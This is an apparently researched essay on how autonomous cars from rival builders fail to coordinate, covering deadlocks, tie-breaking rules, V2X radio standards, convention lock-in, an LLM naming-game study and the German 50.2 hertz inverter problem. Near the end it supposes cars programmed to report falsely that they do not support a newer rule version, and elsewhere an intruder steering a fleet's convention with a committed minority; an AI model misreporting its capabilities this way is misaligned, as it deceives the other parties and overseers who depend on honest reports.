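| **Scenario** | Two cars merging | Two or three robots merging, overtaking or racing |
| **Why the plans differed** | Different starting guesses | Each robot chose the equilibrium best for itself |
| **Replanning** | About 69 times a second in a separate three-car test | Apparently once a second |
| **How far ahead each plan reached** | 3 seconds in the same three-car test | To the robots' goals |
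| **Failure recorded** | Plans that differed | Collisions |
| **Result** | Mismatches fell from about a third of runs to 2% | Collisions in almost all scenarios |

### Accident or preference

The most likely explanation for the difference is that the mismatch in the first test was accidental, while the robots in the second test had an incentive to choose differently. ALGAMES did not look for the equilibrium that favoured its own car, so once the cars' movements ruled out one order, neither car had any incentive to keep planning for it.

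If each car always chooses the equilibrium that is best for itself, both plan to go first on the narrow street, and they repeat that choice each time they replan until one can no longer carry it out. This kind of mismatch is also more likely to end in a crash than an accidental one. If accidental mismatches were evenly split between both cars going and both waiting, each car would average −5 in them. When both try to go first, each gets −10 every time.

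The tests also differed in how often the machines replanned and how many machines there were, which could explain part of the result. Two cars driving towards each other at 10 metres per second each are 20 metres closer after one second, but only 29 centimetres closer after one sixty-ninth of a second. In the overtaking scenario, the fastest robot was 70 centimetres long and could travel at 10 metres per second, so it could cover 14 times its own length in the second before its next decision. The robots might have braked in time if they had replanned more often. Three robots also have more passing orders to disagree about than two.

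ALGAMES tends to stay near its existing plan, while the nested search considers very different equilibria each time and can jump between them. Le Cleac'h and colleagues counted differences between plans, so their 2% is not a collision rate.

An experiment that neither group ran could separate these explanations. It would use one program and one set of scenarios, and vary only the source of the mismatch and the rate of replanning. If preferences are the main cause, self-interested cars would keep colliding even at 69 plans a second, while cars with different starting guesses would mostly recover even at one plan a second.

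Until somebody does, the ALGAMES result is best read as evidence that cars can recover from poor first guesses. It is less reassuring about cars that two companies have both tuned to be assertive, or about the two tie-breakers on the hill. Neither the order of arrival nor the slope changes as the cars approach, so each car can replan hundreds of times and still reach the same answer it started with.

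### When both cars give way

Adaptive cars can also fail to get past each other because each yields when the other moves. Suppose A and B have stopped face to face. Each starts once the other has been still for two seconds, and stops if the other moves. After two seconds, both start. Half a second later, each detects that the other is moving, and both stop. Two seconds after that, they start again, and the cycle repeats, so neither gets through even though each responds sensibly to what the other just did.

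For persistent mismatches, Le Cleac'h and colleagues recommend the method of Peters and colleagues, in which a car infers the other's equilibrium and switches to it. This can fail if both cars do it. If A switches from "A first" to "B first" while B switches from "B first" to "A first", their plans still conflict. If each car switches independently with probability *s*, the chance that exactly one does so is 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is at most 50% per attempt.

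*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2019) models how cars approaching a junction determine which one leads. The nearer car leads. If neither is nearer, the lead goes to the car on the other's right, or else to the one going straight while the other turns. If none of these rules settles which car leads, both class themselves as followers and drive cautiously. An earlier model, in which cars could only stop or go, deadlocked in almost half of its runs with six cars.

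Complete driving programs have the same weakness. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, each time putting several copies of the same program on a simulated road. In one deadlock, a car going straight stops for a car turning left, which has stopped for it. The researchers' software draws an arrow from each stationary car to any car whose predicted path conflicts with its own, and reports a deadlock if the arrows form a closed loop. It found about 188 deadlock scenarios, compared with 59 for the next-best method. These figures do not measure how often deadlocks would occur in ordinary traffic, because the software deliberately steered cars towards the same place at the same time.

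Random choice is the most common way out of this kind of deadlock. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) cites a computer science result that deterministic choices alone cannot prevent it, though this holds only for machines that have no tie-breaker. In that paper's model, a car that detects a deadlock sets off with probability 0.25. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Decision Making for Multiple Vehicles at Roundabout* (2019) uses a probability of 0.5.

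Suppose two cars facing each other both used one of these probabilities in every round.

| Probability of starting | Exactly one starts | Both start | Average rounds needed | Average false starts per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 50% | 25% | 2 | 0.5 |
| **0.25** | 37.5% | 6.25% | 2.7 | 0.17 |

With the lower probability, the cars take slightly longer but avoid two-thirds of the false starts, in which both move at the same time. A car can also make false starts less dangerous by creeping. In the model by Li and colleagues, a stopped car that tries to go first uses the gentlest acceleration available, whereas in the other two models it accelerates at 10 metres per second squared, as hard as a very fast sports car.

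Two cars can clear a mismatch without randomness if they wait for different lengths of time. If A waits two seconds and B waits four, A starts, and B detects this half a second later and stays put. The difference between the waits has to exceed the time a car needs to detect movement. If B waited 2.3 seconds, it would start before it had detected A. *Distributed Motion Coordination Using Convex Feasible Set Based Model Predictive Control* (2021) applies the same idea to moving cars. Two cars with mirror-image plans get stuck travelling side by side, unable to reach their intended lanes, until the software gives one a higher target speed.

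A car can also make an early movement it will not take back. If A reverses into a space between parked cars, only "B first" remains, and B's sensors can detect A's movement. Committing to yield is safer than committing to go, because two cars that both make room do not crash. *A-DRIVE* (2022), a set of recovery rules for cars with radios, has the car nearer a passing space back up. The choice also depends on how many vehicles are queuing behind each car, since those vehicles would have to reverse too.

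Hu, Nakamura and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Coordination through Game-Induced Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics*, simulate two cars that approach a pair of toll booths and gradually commit to one each. The software gives each car a number for how strongly it leans towards each booth. Each car's leaning feeds back into itself and into the other's, so a small difference can grow into a decision. With suitable settings, the mathematical model they build on is guaranteed to break deadlocks, even when neither car starts with a preference.

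The start-and-stop loop needs two cars that react at nearly the same moments, so it should be more common between cars of the same make than between cars of different makes. Clashing tie-breakers should be more common between different makes, because cars with the same software share a rule. A company could therefore fix the loop within its own fleet, and its cars could still jam when they meet a competitor's.

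### What street videos leave out

Videos such as the one of the Austin standoff cannot settle whether mismatches clear this way, because people seldom film encounters that go well, and some of those would have begun as mismatches. A mismatch that cleared in 0.2 seconds would look to a bystander like two cars passing normally, and the conflict between their plans could be found only in the companies' logs.

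Crash records also don't show how often mismatches cause accidents. Engle and colleagues suggest that mismatches could explain accidents in which a human driver misjudged another's path or speed. They cite a 2013 report according to which such misjudgments were a factor in at least 13% of American accidents. But a driver can misjudge a car's speed and still be right about who should go first.

### A test between rival companies' cars

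The direct way to settle the dispute is to test the driving software that several companies use in cross-play with one another. Testing each company's software against scripted traffic would not be enough. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car avoids a scripted vehicle, but when both cars are self-driving, with the same starting points and destinations, they collide because each reacts to the other.

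Their method uses an evolutionary search to create scenarios with many varied interactions and as few cars as possible. It detects an interaction when a car's new plan differs markedly from its last one and another road user probably caused the change. They applied it to two driving programs in separate simulators, FrenetiX on motorways and suburban roads and Baidu's Apollo in cities. Cheng and colleagues also tested one program at a time. To test whether a mismatch between different companies' programs clears, such tools would need to run those programs in the same scenario.

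Suppose five companies each supplied their current software in a form that competitors could run but not read. There would be ten pairings between companies, plus five in which a program meets itself. Each pair of cars should be tested on the same narrow streets, merges and junctions, then swap places and repeat the tests. The cars should arrive at nearly the same time in many runs, because a clear difference in arrival can hide a disagreement. The simulator should also imitate the sensors, since giving the programs exact positions would hide errors like the ones that led Talos to hit Skynet.

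The organisers should report three rates for every pairing:

- **Collisions**, as a share of meetings, with their severity.
- **Deadlocks**, as the share of meetings in which the cars block each other for longer than a fixed limit, such as 30 seconds.
- **Delay**, as the extra time each car takes compared with a plan from a single coordinator.

They need all three because a car that always waits could avoid every collision and still block the street. Delay should be broken down by company, so that a car that gets through quickly by forcing others to stop does not look like a good partner. Records of the cars' plans would also show how many meetings began as mismatches and how long those mismatches took to clear.

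The rates should come from meetings sampled to resemble real traffic. Scenarios from a search for failures help find faults, but they would exaggerate how often those faults occur. If a pairing had no collisions in 30,000 independent meetings, the organisers could be 95% confident that its true collision rate was below about one in 10,000. Testing ten pairings this way, at 30 seconds a meeting, would take 2,500 hours of simulated driving, which could be split across many computers.

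Each pairing should run once with the companies' ordinary software and no radio link, and again with a common tie-breaker added. If rivals' cars did nearly as well without the tie-breaker as with it, replanning would be clearing most of the mismatches. If they kept getting stuck until the tie-breaker was added, the companies would need to agree on a rule before their cars met.

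## Whether rival builders would adopt one convention, and could later change it

If rivals' cars need a common tie-breaker, their builders have to choose it, and a rule that is better for every company than clashing tie-breakers can still favour some of them. On the narrow street, one plausible rule is that the vehicle that can reverse more easily gives way. Zoox's robotaxi drives equally well in either direction, so it would give way to nearly every other car and get an average payoff of 2, while the other cars would get 3. Under arrival order, both would average 2.5. Zoox would still do better under the reversing rule than with clashing tie-breakers, which average −1.25, so it could accept the rule and still spend years arguing for a different one.

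### How much the choice of equilibrium matters

In *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022) calculated how much drivers can lose by settling on a poor equilibrium. They used the price of anarchy, the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost that any combination of paths could achieve. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium has the lowest achievable total cost.

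Their model divides the road into small cells of space and time. It gives a car a penalty for each cell the car uses, and a larger one when other cars use the same cell. To represent the risk of driving close together, it also penalizes each car for the cells around it. Each car also has its own penalties, such as those for travel time and hard acceleration, which do not depend on where the other cars are.

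Their formula limits the price of anarchy to 2.5 if the charge for a cell rises in proportion to the number of cars using it and personal costs are negligible. The limit falls to 1.6 if each car's personal costs are at least as large as its costs from being near others. It rises to about 9.6 if personal costs are negligible but the charge can grow with the square of the number of cars.

The proof assumes that each car commits to its whole path at the start. Zanardi and colleagues also trained simulated cars that could react to one another, in groups of two to four at a junction and a merge. Separate training runs produced different "driving cultures", in which the cars went in different orders. The worst equilibrium found in each setting was between 16% and 41% worse than the best result. These figures are probably too low, because only five to ten training runs succeeded in each setting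 and they may have missed worse equilibria.

A loss of 41% is small compared with the harm of a collision. But the price of anarchy applies only when all the cars follow the same equilibrium, so it leaves out the losses when they follow different ones. It also adds up everyone's payoffs without considering how they are divided. On the narrow street, both orders of passing have the same total payoff, but the order determines which car gets the larger share. The public therefore has less reason than the builders to care which convention is adopted, and more reason to want a quick agreement.

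### A reputation for never yielding

A builder can also gain if its rivals know that its cars never yield. Suppose company P announces this, and company Q's software can recognise P's cars. Q's cars then do best by yielding, so P's car gets 3 and Q's gets 2 whenever they meet. If Q makes the same announcement and both companies keep to it, each car gets −10.

Suppose P has to decide without knowing whether Q will refuse to yield, and that otherwise the cars follow arrival order. If *x* is the chance that Q refuses, P averages 3 − 13*x* by refusing, and 2.5 − 0.5*x* by following arrival order and yielding whenever Q refuses. Refusing is better only if *x* is below 4%. If emergency braking turned every crash into a standstill worth 0, refusing would be better whenever *x* was below 20%, so better brakes make refusing less risky.

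The tactic works best for the company that announces it first, before its rivals have tuned their own cars. The announcement also has to be believable, which is difficult when the company could use a software update to make its cars start yielding the next day. A large fleet already on the road is more convincing than an announcement, because rivals can observe how it behaves.

### Two radios for one purpose

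The car industry has already had a long contest over a common standard for the radios that vehicles use to message each other. Dedicated short-range communications (DSRC) is based on Wi-Fi. Cellular V2X (C-V2X) comes from mobile phone technology but lets cars communicate directly, without a phone mast. Either would have served the purpose, but the two are incompatible, according to *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2021) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the use of radio frequencies in the United States.

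In 1999 the FCC reserved 75 megahertz of radio spectrum around 5.9 gigahertz for transport, but carmakers made little use of it. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2014), a notice from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, offered the explanation that no single manufacturer would have an incentive to build cars that could communicate with other vehicles if no others could do so.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017) proposed to require DSRC in all new cars and light trucks. It would have let builders use another radio only if that radio could communicate with DSRC. NHTSA estimated that two safety functions using V2V messages would prevent hundreds of thousands of crashes and more than a thousand deaths a year.

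Most organisations that commented supported a mandate, according to the Federal Register (2023) notice that eventually withdrew the proposal. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, objected in *CEI Comments to NHTSA on Vehicle to Vehicle Communications* that the regulator had not properly considered alternatives to DSRC. C-V2X was by then gaining supporters in the industry.

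In November 2020, the FCC opened the lower 45 megahertz of the band to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi. It kept the upper 30 for transport and required users there to move from DSRC to C-V2X. The FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) lists the reasons for the decision: the expected DSRC services had not appeared in 20 years, other technologies could provide many of the same safety features, and faster Wi-Fi would benefit the public. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2022. NHTSA withdrew its proposal in November 2023, citing the new radio technology and the changes to the band.

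The two American regulators therefore backed different standards. NHTSA proposed to put DSRC in every new car, and less than four years later the FCC decided to phase it out. A carmaker that fitted DSRC early would have paid for a radio that was to be phased out. General Motors fitted it in one Cadillac model, and Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X* notes that North American installations dropped considerably when production of that car ended in 2020.

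Europe had a similar dispute. In March 2019, the European Commission adopted a rule that favoured ITS-G5, the European relative of DSRC. Volkswagen supported ITS-G5 and fitted it to the Golf, while BMW and Deutsche Telekom wanted the rule to allow cellular technology too. In July, the member states blocked the rule, leaving carmakers free to choose either radio. China avoided the contest by reserving 20 megahertz of the band for C-V2X in 2018.

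The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of 5GAA, an industry association that promotes C-V2X, says that the bodies that give new cars safety ratings are considering V2X. China's is exploring warnings triggered by C-V2X for its 2027 programme. Europe's is considering, in its plan for 2029, using V2X in tests of systems that intervene in the driving.

| | Radio for direct messages in late 2026 | Pressure on carmakers to fit it |
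|---|---|---|
| **United States** | C-V2X, with DSRC due to end on 14 December 2026 | No mandate |
| **Europe** | ITS-G5 or C-V2X | Possible credit in safety ratings from 2029 |
| **China** | C-V2X | Possible credit in safety ratings from 2027 |

Connected-vehicle equipment in the United States is only now being certified under the FCC's new requirements. Kapsch TrafficCom (2026), which makes roadside radios, announced in January that one of its products was the first to be certified.

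A common radio standard would not settle which car goes first. The message in NHTSA's proposal contained facts such as a car's speed, heading and braking, so builders would also need to agree on how cars should behave, or at least on a common protocol for coordinating manoeuvres.

### Whether to fit a radio that few others have

Mobility Engineering's *Automakers to Blame for Potential Loss of V2X Spectrum* argues that the industry alone is to blame for leaving the band almost unused for 20 years. But each company's delay may have been sensible, given what the others were doing.

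A builder deciding whether to fit a radio faces the same kind of choice as the vehicles in the close-following game. Suppose a radio costs 3 over a car's life and brings a benefit of 4 if every other vehicle has one. If a fraction *q* of the vehicles the car meets have one, the benefit is 4*q*, so the radio is worth fitting only when *q* is above 3/4.

Old cars keep *q* low for years. Suppose every builder starts fitting the radio today, each car lasts 15 years, and owners replace one-fifteenth of the fleet every year. The equipped share then rises steadily from zero to 100% over 15 years. Over the life of a car sold on the first day, an average of 50% of the vehicles it meets are equipped, so its radio costs 3 and brings 2. The radios do not repay their cost in cars sold during roughly the first four and a half years, but every later buyer gains. A builder that considers only its own customers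 would therefore prefer to wait until the fifth year to join, but if every builder waits for the others to start, the share stays at zero.

With a cheaper radio that costs 1, the threshold is 25%, and even the first buyers gain if all builders start together. A builder with 10% of the market still cannot reach the threshold alone, because at most 10% of vehicles would ever have the radio. Microwave Journal forecast that without a mandate, only 16% of the vehicles built in North America in 2030 would have V2X.

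In 2017, NHTSA identified another reason for the delay. A buyer who pays for a radio also protects people in other equipped cars, who pay nothing towards it. Economists call this a network externality. Buyers who ignore the benefit to others will buy fewer radios than would be best for everyone, even if they correctly predict what other buyers will do.

Robotaxi companies are in a better position because each owns many of the cars its vehicles meet. If a company uses a radio only when its cars meet other robotaxis on narrow streets, and 80% of those encounters are with its own cars, the radio passes the 3/4 threshold before any rival joins.

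### Mandates, purchases, liability and pledges

A mandate removes each company's fear of being the only one to pay. ITS America, a group that promotes transport technology, supported a mandate for vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication for this reason. *Performance-Based Standards Needed for V2V Communication* (Hopper, 2017) argued on the group's behalf that a mandate would solve the "Chicken and Egg" problem. In aviation, the US Congress passed a law in 1987 requiring large airliners to carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, so no airline had to wait for its competitors.

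Regulators could choose the wrong standard, a risk NHTSA acknowledged in 2014. A mandate could also cost a lot without producing the expected benefits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *V2V Mandate Nixed* quotes an estimate of $108 billion in long-term costs for the American proposal. A regulator can reduce that first risk by specifying what a radio must achieve instead of which technology to use, but it must also require all permitted radios to work together, or builders could still choose incompatible ones.

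A large buyer can start a standard without a law. In 2014, NHTSA planned to work with the federal government's purchasing agency to put radios in some official vehicles. Such purchases help most where the equipped vehicles often meet one another. A city that required radios in its buses, ambulances and refuse trucks could pass the 3/4 threshold at a depot or on a bus lane long before the radios were common elsewhere. The city could also change its requirements in the next contract, which is easier than amending a national law. Safety ratings similarly give private buyers a reason to prefer equipped cars.

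Courts can encourage companies to adopt a standard device by making them pay for harm it would have prevented. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device. The comparison with V2X is imperfect because a tug with a radio could receive the forecast whether or not other tugs had one. A carmaker could argue that a V2X radio would have made no difference because the other car did not have one.

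Liability also does little to deter a builder whose cars never yield. Suppose the law made P pay for all the damage whenever its car took Q's turn and the two cars collided. Q's car would then get 0 from a collision instead of −10, but it would get 2 by giving way, so it should still give way. With no crash, P pays nothing and its car still gets 3. A regulator would have to penalise cars for taking another car's turn even when no crash follows, which it could detect by, for example, inspecting their logs. Standoffs are even harder to deal with in court, because few people will sue over a five-minute delay.

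Voluntary agreement is the fastest method if there are few companies and all of them gain. The American carmakers' attempt did not meet those conditions. ITS Digest's *Auto Industry Commits to Deploy 5 Million V2X Radios and Devices* describes their pledge to install at least five million devices in vehicles and infrastructure within five years. According to TechYes, the offer applied only if the FCC abandoned its plan to divide the band. The FCC replied that Americans bought about 17 million new vehicles a year and called the pledge "not an impressive commitment". Even if five million devices had all gone into new vehicles, fewer than 6% of the vehicles sold in those five years would have had one.

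A better pledge would commit each company to fit the radio only if companies with, say, 90% of sales made the same promise. If too few signed, nobody would have to spend anything, so signing would carry little risk. The companies would still have to agree on which radio to fit, and one with a large market share could refuse to sign until the others accepted its choice.

Requiring a common tie-breaker for robotaxis as a condition of their operating permits looks more practical than any of these methods alone. The companies already need official permission in many places, the rule would take little work to program, and a regulator could apply it to every operator on the same date. The companies could draft the rule themselves, and the regulator would choose one if they missed a deadline.

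### How a population gets stuck

Once builders share a convention, each has a reason to keep it even if another would be better for everyone. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), the economist Peyton Young studied how populations move between conventions. In his model, people meet at random and play a coordination game. Each remembers a sample of what others did recently, chooses the best reply to it, and occasionally makes a mistake. Enough mistakes in a short time can shift the whole population to a different convention.

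Young found that when mistakes are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in the convention that takes the most mistakes to overturn. In two-player, two-action games, this is the risk-dominant convention, even if everyone would be better off with the other.

In the close-following game, suppose each vehicle looks at ten recent choices by others, and vehicles depart from the prevailing convention by mistake 10% of the time. If everyone normally follows closely, a vehicle switches to the long gap when it sees at least three long gaps in its ten observations, which happens 7% of the time. If everyone normally keeps a long gap, a vehicle switches to close following only when it sees at least eight others doing so, which has a chance of about one in 2.7 million. The population therefore loses the better convention, close following, easily and hardly ever recovers it by accident.

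Reliable machines could stay stuck with an old convention for longer than people, because software that makes the wrong move one time in a thousand produces far fewer of the accidental deviations that tip populations in Young's model into a new convention. Deliberate changes can be quicker, since one company can update its whole fleet overnight. But a company that switches first suffers mismatches while the others keep the old rule, like the builder with the unusual radio.

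On the narrow street, "first to arrive goes" and "first to arrive waits" are equally good and equally risky, so Young's result gives no reason to expect one over the other. Switching to the new rule would be worthwhile for everyone else only once a majority followed it.

### Conventions among language-model agents

An experiment with artificial agents suggests that a much smaller group can sometimes be enough. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had copies of one language model play a naming game. The program repeatedly paired two of 24 agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see the results of its last five games. The instructions did not mention a larger group or offer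 any reward for agreement beyond the current pair.

All the populations still converged on one letter. They did so within about 15 rounds with three of the four models, which dated from 2023 and 2024, and more slowly with the oldest. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no preference in their first choice. In one test with only Q and M, the agents initially chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By the third game they chose it about 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to equivalent histories depending on which letter had succeeded. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this bias. A convention that emerges among cars could likewise favour some of them even if no builder intended it.

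Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose the other letter. With one model, a committed group of 2%, a single agent in a population of 48, was enough to overturn an established convention. With another model, it took 67%. The size needed also depended on the letter, since a weaker convention was easier to displace. One model's populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Ashery and colleagues note that the threshold was about 25% in an experiment with people.

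Short memories are one plausible reason a minority can win. If a quarter of the population is committed to a new letter, about 10% of agents that remember only their last five games will have met it in at least three of them. If those agents switch, the others meet the new letter more often, and the change can spread. An agent that remembered hundreds of games would be much less likely to mistake a quarter of the population for a majority.

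A committed minority can move a population off a bad convention, but the same method could be used to attack a good one. A company or an intruder that controlled a few hundred cars could try to teach the rest a rule that favoured it. Cars would be harder to influence than these agents if their builders kept the tie-breaker fixed, while cars that learned from every encounter would be more exposed. The analogy is limited because an agent lost 50 points for a wrong letter, whereas a wrong turn can wreck a car. Each population also consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment did not test how agents from rival builders would settle on a convention.

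### Changing sides in one night

Sweden deliberately changed a convention in 1967, when it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Voters had rejected the change by a large majority in 1955, but parliament approved it in 1963. Neighbouring countries already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left.

The change took four years to prepare. Crews rebuilt junctions and put up new signs, which they kept covered until the day. Bus companies bought or converted vehicles so that passengers could board from the right, and the government ran a publicity campaign. In the early hours of 3 September, the authorities banned most traffic. Any vehicles still on the road had to stop shortly before five o'clock, cross carefully to the other side, and wait until five before driving on. The authorities then imposed temporary speed limits. Accidents did not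 surge, probably because drivers were taking extra care.

A gradual change would have been disastrous, and the same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose builders replace "first to arrive goes" with "first to arrive waits" a few cars at a time. When a fraction *x* of cars has the new rule, a fraction 2*x*(1 − *x*) of meetings pairs an old car with a new one. This fraction reaches 50% when half the cars are updated, and the average payoff then falls to −1.25. If the updated share rises steadily, a third of all meetings during the changeover will be mismatches.

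Companies usually stagger updates so that a fault affects only a few cars before engineers notice it. They can keep this benefit by separating installation from activation. Each company installs the new rule gradually while its cars continue to use the old one, and tests it in the background by recording what the cars would have done under it. Every car then switches at the same moment. Sweden's covered road signs allowed the same separation.

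Cars that miss the update are the main difficulty. If 1% of cars still follow the old rule after the switch, nearly 2% of meetings will be between cars following different rules. A car that has been in a garage for a month should check that it has the current rule before it drives itself, and builders would have to agree on what it does if it cannot connect.

Hardware takes much longer to change. Cars sold in the European Union automatically call the emergency services after a serious crash, but most existing systems need 2G and 3G phone networks, which operators are shutting down. This may affect up to 66.8 million vehicles, according to a European Commission study cited by 5GAA. The American switch from DSRC to C-V2X is easier because few cars have DSRC. The FCC gave existing users two years to switch, and later said it will cancel the registrations of all remaining DSRC roadside units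 when that period ends.

Builders want to be able to change a convention after adopting it. Crowell & Moring's *Automobile Manufacturers and Technology Companies Push FCC to Accelerate the Adoption* quotes a carmakers' association that asked in 2024 for C-V2X rules flexible enough for the technology to evolve. Flexibility helps only if newer cars can still coordinate with older ones, as the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X does with its predecessor, TCAS.

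### The 50.2 hertz problem

Even a rule that everyone follows correctly can cause a failure, as German engineers realised when solar panels became common. The continental European grid runs at 50 hertz (cycles per second). The frequency rises when generators supply more power than people use and falls when they supply less. German rules required small solar installations to disconnect if the frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. The inverter, which converts a panel's output for the grid, did this automatically.

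Disconnecting was a reasonable default for one inverter, since a high frequency meant the grid already had too much power. But by about 2011, Germany had hundreds of thousands of inverters with the same setting. On a sunny day, a small rise in frequency could have disconnected many gigawatts of generation almost at once. The continental grid kept about 3 gigawatts in reserve for sudden losses, so the surplus would have become a severe shortage, with a risk of widespread blackouts.

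Older solar inverters in Germany were set to switch off when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz, and there was a realistic danger that many would do so at once. In November 2006, when there was less solar power, the European grid split into three parts and the frequency in one of them rose well above 50.2 hertz. In 2012, a German ordinance required grid operators to have about 300,000 existing installations modified. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises from 50.2 to 51.5 hertz.

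Autonomous cars could have the same weakness. Suppose every car in a city stops after ten seconds without a network connection. Stopping may be the safest choice for one car, but if the network fails, thousands of cars will stop at once, some of them in junctions or outside fire stations, and the traffic jam will delay the people sent to move them.

This kind of failure comes from rules that make every machine respond to the same event in the same way at the same time. A tie-breaker such as arrival order avoids this by giving the two cars different roles. Sharing software adds to the danger, because one undetected fault can affect every car that runs it.

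### Changing versions and spreading out failures

Supporters of common rules reply that engineers can design for both problems from the beginning. Version negotiation makes a convention easier to replace. Two cars exchange lists of the rule versions they support and use the newest one they share. If one supports versions 1 to 3 and the other supports versions 1 and 2, they use version 2. Web browsers and servers choose their security protocols in much the same way. New cars can then adopt a better rule while old cars are still on the road, without causing mismatches among cars that can communicate.

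Because the old version has to remain available, a builder whose cars do better under version 2 can program them to report falsely that they don't support version 3. The standard should therefore give every version an end date, as the FCC did with DSRC.

A lost message can also leave the two cars using different versions, so the safe default and the fallback tie-breaker for failed exchanges must be the same in every version. Cars without a radio cannot negotiate, so every version would have to remain compatible with ordinary traffic law.

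Staggered thresholds reduce the risk of a shared failure. If inverters had cut-off points spread evenly between 50.3 and 51.5 hertz, a rise to 50.4 would disconnect about one in twelve. Cars that lose their connection could similarly wait different lengths of time before pulling over. If a thousand cars spread their stops evenly over ten minutes, fewer than two would stop each second, and many might regain the connection first. Builders must not set their own delays, because every company would make its own cars stop last. Drawing the delay at random, or deriving it from the vehicle's identification number, would share the early stops among all companies.

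Builders can give cars different delays before they give up, but all cars need the same rule for who goes first, because two cars with different rules could both wait or both go. A standard would therefore have to specify which settings must be identical and which must differ.

The default also needs testing with large numbers of machines. Switching off at 50.2 hertz was safe for a single inverter but dangerous when all of them did it together. Instead of stopping immediately, a car might do better to continue slowly, using only its onboard sensors, to the nearest place where it can stop without blocking others. A simulation should then disconnect a whole city's fleet at once, including cars with older versions, and measure how many streets stay open.
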